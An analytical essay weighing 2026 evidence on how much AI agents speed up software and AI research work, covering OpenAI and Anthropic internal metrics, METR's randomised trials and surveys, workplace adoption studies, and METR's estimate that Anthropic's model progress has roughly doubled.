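Benchmarks and staged projects leave out the half-explained requests and broken tools of ordinary work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The labs have the best evidence on this gap because their researchers use agents all day.

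OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from its own researchers, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. However, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks.

Human interventions make the success rates look better than the agents' unaided ability, since some of those tasks would presumably have failed without help. That doesn't mean half would have failed, because an intervention might be a crucial correction or just a researcher changing her mind about what she wanted. OpenAI also left out tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably removed much of the exploratory work where agents struggle most.

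Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is compatible with the intervention figure, because human interns also need help with a day's work.

Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, is much more pessimistic about OpenAI's chart. He takes it to show that the length of tasks agents can complete with 80% success stayed at about 15 minutes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports a similar argument from the writer Theo Jaffee, who notes that OpenAI's agents haven't fully automated even the smaller research tasks.

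Rising success rates and a flat 80% horizon can both be true. The figures below are invented, but they show how:

| Time a person would need | Success in January | Success in July |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 81% | 82% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 68% | 70% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 52% | 65% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 55% |

Agents improve in every row of the table, and by 20 points on the longest tasks. The 80% horizon hardly moves because success still drops below 80% at around 15 minutes. The 50% horizon grows a lot because by July agents complete even the longest tasks more than half the time. Someone could use this table to argue that agents are improving quickly or that they are barely improving, depending on which horizon they cite.

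Which threshold to use depends on how hard the results are to check. If a researcher can see in a minute whether an agent has fixed her code, a 50% success rate on a four-hour task saves her a lot of time. If checking takes as long as doing the work, she needs an agent that is nearly always right. The 80% threshold is therefore more relevant to replacing researchers, and the 50% threshold to helping them. An 80% horizon measured on real work can also stay short however capable the models become. If one request in six is so vague that any assistant would get it wrong, success can't rise much above 83% even on short tasks, so a slight drop on longer tasks takes it below 80%.

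The newer data in Naam's follow-up post show some growth after June, so "flat" was probably a little too strong. The gap between this measure and METR's is still large. Naam relies on OpenAI's data because Anthropic hasn't released comparably detailed figures.

Anthropic's figures are more favorable. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The test is stricter than OpenAI's in one way, because a session counts as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. But another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and Anthropic sorts tasks by how loosely the user described them, not by how long they take. In one example Anthropic gives, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with very little explanation.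 Claude tested one setting at a time and, in about two hours, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This would normally take two to three days. The engineer hadn't specified a method, but Claude had a clear measure of success, which Kirgis's agents lacked, because the jobs had to stop crashing.

OpenAI's breakdown of its agents' output by research phase shows that every kind of activity grew between January and August, with big increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers, and several others saw attendance fall. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, but this is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because planning takes few words. An agent could make the most important decision of a month-long project in one paragraph and then write 50,000 lines of code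 to carry it out. OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities is better evidence of human control.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how automated its AI research was as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used internal work records, including Slack messages, to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was at level 5 (full autonomy). More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3 ("collaborates").

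Anthropic says it used its own models to make these ratings, so in effect Claude read the records and judged how much of the work Claude had led. A model might give itself too much credit, or it might take an agent's confident message as proof that the job was finished. If the bias was the same in February and August, it would distort the 26% figure more than the trend. But the trend could also be off if agents now write more of the records than they used to.

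The index is also likely to miss some decisions. A research director may cancel a project in a short conversation that leaves much less of a record than an agent's bug fixes, or none at all. A person also still makes the initial request at level 4, so a lab could in principle reach 100% at that level while people chose every project and approved every result.

This should make forecasters careful about extending the trend. Moving from level 3 to level 4 means a person gives an agent broader instructions and checks on it less often. Moving to level 5 means doing without that person, which requires the agent to notice when its own work has gone wrong. Fast progress to level 4 doesn't guarantee fast progress to level 5. The figures are also better evidence about who does the work than about how fast it goes, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,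 calls them the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

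Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong, which made the human easier to beat, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of the time. They should have won far more often if the judge simply preferred suggestions from Claude. The result also shows how much the score depends on which moments were chosen.

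Combining the two sets gives a rough idea of how the model would do overall. If *p* is the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and the rest are strong moves, the model's win rate is:

0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

If one decision in five is a detour, the model wins about 29% of the time. It reaches 50% only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions are detours, and a researcher who took that many would be very bad at the job. The calculation is crude because many real decisions are neither detours nor especially strong. Even a 20% win rate doesn't mean the other suggestions were bad, because when a researcher has already found a good next step, a good assistant will often suggest much the same thing.

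The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins out of 129, is more interesting because both models were tested on the same moments. If the two results were independent, the difference would be about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. Anthropic calls it an "early signal" that AI systems are getting better at the judgement calls that research depends on, which seems about right.

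The test covers only part of what people mean by judgement. The researcher had already chosen the problem, and her earlier work on it with Claude gave the model plenty of context. Choosing a next step is useful day to day, and Anthropic argues that research is largely a chain of such decisions. But the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made some of their worst mistakes over longer stretches. They dropped good hypotheses on thin evidence, then spent days making small revisions to a paper that needed a new approach. Each revision may have looked sensible when the agent made it.

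### Whether most progress is incremental

Anthropic doubts that people's remaining advantage in judgement will hold AI research back much. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, it says, most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already very good at this work. So even if it never develops good judgement, each human could direct far more research than before, and progress would keep speeding up.

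The first step is hard to dispute, since AI research doesn't need a breakthrough like the Transformer every month. But incremental research can still take a lot of judgement, as the shadow evaluations showed. Finding a better way to detect unfamiliar data in tables was ordinary conference research that would not have transformed the field, and the agents still failed at it because they didn't know when a question needed a better experiment or when an answer was good enough.

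Anthropic has a reasonable reply: labs do a different mix of work from academics. Much of what labs want is measurable, such as a cheaper training run or a higher score on a coding test, and agents can make progress on measurable goals. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their results might not apply to more incremental questions, and that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If nine-tenths of a lab's progress comes from well-defined targets, Anthropic's claim is mostly right, but Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown needed to check this.

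Experiments on large models also need scarce chips, and Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. Imagine a lab that can run ten large experiments a month, when 2% of its ideas are good. If it picks at random, it will find one good idea every five months on average, whether it has 50 ideas or 1,000. With perfect judgement, it would find one good idea in the first month from a pool of 50, and ten from a pool of 1,000. Agents that produce more ideas therefore help a lab much more if it can tell which ones to test. On this view, automation makes judgement more valuable, at least while computing power is limited.

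A lab can get around this if small experiments predict the results of large ones. It could have agents try all 1,000 ideas on tiny models and then test the ten best on a large one, without anybody needing much taste. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, makes a similar argument. He thinks AI research is like the kind of mathematics that AI is already good at, in which huge persistence turns up many easy results. He notes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, while a recent one, by his account, solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set in mathematics, in 88 hours.

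The comparison with mathematics works best for small experiments with a clear score, and less well for scaling the results up to a large model. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and a correct proof stays correct, but a training trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The only sure way to find out is to test it on the large one, which takes far more computing power. In Anthropic's own supervision study, the method that recovered 97% of the gap did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. How often small results hold up at scale probably matters more to this argument than how often researchers have brilliant ideas. Labs presumably have good data on this, because they regularly decide which small results to try on large models.

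Anthropic also replies, more boldly, that taste may be one more ability AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test gives this some support. The failed papers also support it indirectly, because the AI reviewers spotted many of the same flaws as the human experts, even though the agents writing the papers couldn't fix them. If AI systems can reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use their verdicts as a signal for training judgement. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. An inexpensive test would be to give the same AI reviewers a mix of strong and weak human papers, all unpublished.

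## How much faster AI tools make developers and researchers

An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save its user a lot of time, so success rates are a poor guide to uplift. Published estimates range from slightly below 1, meaning AI tools slow people down, to about 4. The most rigorous studies tend to give the lowest figures, but they are also the oldest, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread comes from their better methods and how much from the weaker models they tested. Nearly all the estimates are for software developers, whose work resembles the build phase of AI research more than the other five phases.

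### Randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to decide at random when people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR between February and June 2025, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were old and large, typically with over a million lines of code.

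Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, most worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers described every task before the draw, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting one task into three or by writing longer code.

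Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 1 / 1.19, or about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and many said the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects. These findings suggest that the trial understates the benefit for developers who are new to a codebase or starting a fresh one. Becker and colleagues also note that heavy AI users may have been less likely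 to sign up.

An earlier randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company fits this explanation. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the average gain was 26%, concentrated among junior staff. Senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date, because agents have improved greatly since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trial's more lasting finding is that experienced developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points. Even after weeks of using it, they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

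METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the following February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

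Some developers refused to join the study because random assignment would have made them do half their tasks without AI. Others joined but did not submit certain tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had done this. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, she needs 438 minutes instead of 600, a saving of 27%. If she submits only the first six to a trial, even a perfectly run one will measure a saving of 5%. This bias grows as AI improves, because developers become more reluctant to submit tasks that they might be randomly assigned to do without it.

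METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Smaller problems also affected the timing. Some developers worked on a second task while an agent handled the first, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

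METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the new data suggest a "material" speed-up from recent models. That is a sensible guess, but it rests on what developers told METR and on reasoning about the missing tasks, since the raw figures are compatible with no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst's attempt to estimate how much the selection matters, puts the speed-up at about 6% across the whole sample and about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor AI. Correcting for the missing tasks and people might therefore triple the estimate, but it would still be far below what the labs' staff report.

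METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. It could assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop them from holding back tasks but make volunteers even harder to find. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would be less realistic than letting developers bring their own. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

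### What happens when companies adopt AI tools

Studies of ordinary workplaces avoid the refusal problem because nobody has to give up AI, but the researchers can't control who uses it or when.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their output within a year, which he chose to measure in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

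Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. Her output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the factor attributed to AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

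Their main estimate by this method is 1.46. The gain is about 12% when a developer first adopts AI, and the rest builds up over months of use. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, since a short trial would measure little more than the initial gain. But the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at roughly 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute a company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. Developers also chose how heavily to use AI, and more productive developers may use it more.

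He and his colleagues found little sign that engineers were inflating their pull request counts to meet a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Human code review didn't keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. Over the study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over the work that people no longer did. Developers later undid changes at the same rate as before, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but wouldn't reveal code that is slowly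 becoming harder to maintain.

The 1.46 estimate measures how many more changes people produce, and it probably overstates how much more useful work they do. It comes from a company with near-ideal conditions for AI tools, including no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's trial used old projects, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

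Microsoft researchers Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) found a gain of similar size in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, which compared 16,223 of the company's engineers with themselves from week to week. After adjusting for hours spent coding, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Microsoft's Copilot tool most than in weeks when they didn't use it. This method removes differences between people and between busy and quiet weeks, but it can't fully remove differences between kinds of work. An engineer may use Copilot heavily in a week of many small, easy changes and not at all in a week spent on one obscure bug, which would make Copilot look more useful than it is.

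Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week one year earlier. (A developer from the same year might be using AI without leaving a trace.) Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased their activity by very different amounts depending on where Demirer and colleagues measured it:

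| What they counted | Multiple after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase often quoted from this study, and the 1.3 for releases is a 30% increase. Demirer and colleagues say releases rose less because people still have to review code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other.

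A simplified version of their model shows how strong a limit that is. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into software, both equal to 1 before AI arrives, and give them equal weight:

output = (½ *C*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add only a fraction of a percent more. Raising output much further would take more human effort, or AI that takes over the human part.

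Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces they examined and changed little on the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

Releases probably understate the gain, because one release can contain many more improvements than it used to. The sample also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, including the code AI labs use to train models. Commits and lines probably overstate the gain, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to start something big. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on recent activity, but they can't see what each developer was planning to do next.

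Other companies have also had trouble after the code is written. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all rose several times faster.

AI labs probably resemble the company He studied more than the open-source projects METR studied. Much of their code is recent, they can use their own models freely, and their staff have had longer to learn to use them. This suggests that AI tools speed up coding at the labs more than METR's figures show. But researchers also decide what to test and wait for experiments to run, and none of these studies measured those parts of the work.

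### Time saved, output and value

The question "how much faster are you?" becomes ambiguous once people can choose what to do with the time AI saves. For example, a researcher might go from finishing ten tasks in a 40-hour week, at four hours each, to finishing twenty with agents, at two hours each. Of the ten extra tasks, five are things she would have done by hand if she had had the time. The other five are dashboards and speculative side experiments that would not have been worth four hours each.

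We can value each of her original tasks at 1. The five worthwhile extras get 0.8 each, since she was presumably already doing the most important tasks first, and the five marginal ones get 0.2 each.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much time did AI save on the work she did before? | 10 × (4 − 2) hours | 20 hours a week |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken by hand? | (20 × 4) − 40 hours | 40 hours |
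| How much more did she finish? | 20 / 10 | 2 times as much |
| How much more was it worth? | (10 + 4 + 1) / 10 | 1.5 times as much |

All four answers are correct. She could truthfully tell her manager that AI saved her 40 hours, but without AI she would not have spent half of those hours on those tasks. A lab that wants to know how quickly its research will progress needs the answer in the last row, but most studies measure one of the others.

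The gap can be much larger. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI. Building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, so the speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. If the website is nearly worthless, the value of the week's work may have fallen, because the academic did four fewer hours of ordinary work.

The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed, when AI lets someone do important work that she couldn't have done before. A case from Anthropic is harder to classify. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so nobody would have spent those four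 years on it. The benefit is what the added reliability is worth to Anthropic, which could be much less than four years of an engineer's pay.

### What people report about their own work

Surveys are cheap and quick, and researchers can use them to ask about value directly. Their main weakness is that respondents have to imagine their own work without AI, which METR's first trial showed they do badly.

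METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made them work 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work: how many months it would have taken to produce the same value without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to hire, and what fraction of last month's value would have remained without AI. The median increases ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the increase in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times in March 2027.

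Even the value figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong feelings about AI seem more likely to finish a long questionnaire. Seven respondents claimed an uplift of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. The 2025 trial may have made them more cautious, perhaps too cautious.

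The March 2025 answer, an uplift of 1.3, is close to what participants in that trial believed they were getting that spring, when they were actually taking longer. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove that its respondents were wrong, but it is a reason to suspect that they were.

A METR (2026) researcher used records of seven colleagues' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate that the tool cut the time needed for the tasks where they used it by a factor of about 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people give agents the tasks that suit agents and may take on some of them only because an agent is available.

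Anthropic's staff report larger gains from AI than METR's respondents do. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the dashboards and side experiments. But it was still about output, and respondents had to imagine how much they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March to have been "somewhat lower", and cites METR's work on overestimates.

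It is unclear how much lower the true uplift is. Participants in the 2025 trial estimated an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by the same factor gives 2.7, and dividing the top of METR's range gives 1.3, but nobody knows whether the factor applies to these estimates. Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with agents than the trial's developers had, which could make them better judges, but they also work for the company that sells the product, which could bias their estimates upward.

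The poll does improve on Anthropic's earlier surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which each had fewer than 20 respondents. When METR reviewed the risk report that used the Opus 4.6 survey, it objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR now recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who have to decide whether the spending on AI is worth it and may be less influenced by how fast their own work felt.

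O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that 132 Anthropic engineers put their productivity gain at 50% in late 2025, a factor of 1.5. The survey of research teams a few months later gave a factor of 4. Some of that rise is probably real, given how much better the models became over the winter. But the two surveys can't show how much, because they covered different groups and may not have measured the same quantity.

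### Counting code and agent hours

The labs also publish figures from their own systems. These figures are precise and don't depend on anyone's memory or optimism, but they measure things only loosely connected to research progress.

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of production code the company merged in May 2026. That probably understates Claude's share a little, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the rest. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when it includes scripts and experimental code. But the share of code Claude writes is almost useless for measuring how much faster it makes engineers. An engineer who spends all day telling Claude exactly what to write and rereading every line might get 100% of her code from it and finish no sooner than before.

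Outside the labs, it is hard to tell even how much code AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and finds traceable AI use in 17% of recent pull requests. The true share is almost certainly higher, because code pasted from a chat window carries no label. The gap between 17% and Anthropic's 80% therefore reflects both a real difference in use and a difference in record-keeping.

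Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. AI-written code can be wordier than a person's, and people accept more of it when they don't have to type it. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad their code.

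Demirer and colleagues' results suggest how large the overstatement could be. In their data, agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, or 8.4 times, which is very close to Anthropic's figure. The same agents increased pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Anthropic's engineers work full-time on a shared product with strict review, unlike many people on GitHub, so more of their extra code is probably useful. Still, an eightfold increase in lines is compatible with quite a small increase in finished work. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck in its own engineering, just as it did at He's company. (The general rule behind such bottlenecks, Amdahl's law, matters more for the pace of AI progress than for one engineer's output.)

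OpenAI measures how long its agents run instead of counting lines of code. It adds up the running time of all its agents, including those started by other agents, and counts every eight hours as one agent-workday. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below 1 until June. eWeek calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day.

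The figure could be too high or too low as a measure of how much research gets done. If a researcher sets three agents on the same bug and keeps the first fix that works, the figure counts the time of all three. It also counts the time of an agent that spends the night on a hopeless idea. But an agent that finishes a person's day of work in ten minutes adds only ten minutes to the total, so a faster model could lower the ratio while doing more work. OpenAI's records also miss some agent use, and its "researchers" include managers and people who maintain the computers.

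Spending has the same weakness. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use, now uses more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth use more than $7,000. At He's company, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. AI use can therefore rise steeply while output rises modestly, at least where nobody has to ration AI.

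OpenAI's most relevant count is the number of experiments per researcher, including only researchers who run experiments. It reached a record in August 2026, which OpenAI links to heavier use of its coding agent, Codex. An experiment is closer to a unit of research than a line of code is, although a bad experiment counts as much as a good one. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown substantially since 2025, and researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without better agents.

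## Whether AI progress itself has sped up

AI labs value uplift mainly because it could make their models improve faster, but a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up model progress by much less. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that making its researchers four times as productive would speed up its overall progress less than twofold, as Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR concluded in November that the company's pace had roughly doubled, which by that estimate would require either a very large uplift or help from something besides AI.

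### How a large uplift shrinks

Part of the loss occurs because AI speeds up only some of the work. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of the original working time goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and agents speed up 80 hours of the work by a factor of 10. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents made their part of the work instant, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could never be more than 5 times as fast.

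Better agents speed up this project mainly by taking over more of the remaining 20 hours. Making them 100 times as fast, instead of 10, raises the overall speedup only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping them at 10 but letting them handle 95 of the 100 hours raises it to 6.9. If the last few hours are mostly research judgement, agents' weakness there limits the speedup far more than those hours' share of the working day suggests. But the law holds only if people keep doing the same mix of work. A researcher who can use agents for engineering can switch to projects that need a lot of it, and her gain may be larger than the formula gives.

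The other limit is computing power. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may then occupy hundreds of chips for a week. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If agents make four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, labour becomes about 3.6 times as productive. If R&D compute (the computing power used to test new ideas) grows as before, software progress, which comes from better methods rather than larger training runs, then goes 3.6^0.55 ≈ 2 times as fast. If better software supplied half of past progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, the models improve (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 times as fast.

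A high labour figure in this formula is also hard to reach. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that a factor of 4 would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but four times as many hours for all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Todd reports Greenblatt's own estimate as about 1.6, which would speed up AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Kwa was more optimistic. He started from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic and found that every economic model he tried gave an uplift above 2, provided that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. Even an uplift of 2 or 3 would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress.

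### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of what its staff could see. It includes:

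- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- the history of efficiency gains in training
- computing power by area of training
- headcount, and which staff deserved credit for which advances
- code output and spending on agents
- internal documents on research that AI systems had done autonomously

METR also held about fifteen interviews, which covered many subjects but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. Two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considers the best informed on measuring acceleration, met with the METR team often and did some of the analysis. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also means METR learned how to interpret the data partly from the company it was assessing.

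The main public evidence comes from the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the bend and 19 after it, the ratio is 1.9.

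METR found that ratio for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for scatter in the scores but not for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied the method, although Rodriguez says that almost every version gave an estimate near two.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the confidential evidence. Most of the staff on the project believe that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because research ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on the growth of computing power.

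METR then looked for the cause, and is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these can't explain why it has lasted. AI fits the timing better, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. In interviews, several researchers said that AI had sped up their area a lot. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR also saw informal staff polls but treated them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

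METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. The guess relies heavily on ruling out other causes, and that argument fails if METR missed one. Outsiders can't check which causes METR considered, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

People still ran the research during this acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though Rodriguez mentions early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the training process. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is right, a lab can double its pace while people still make the key contributions.

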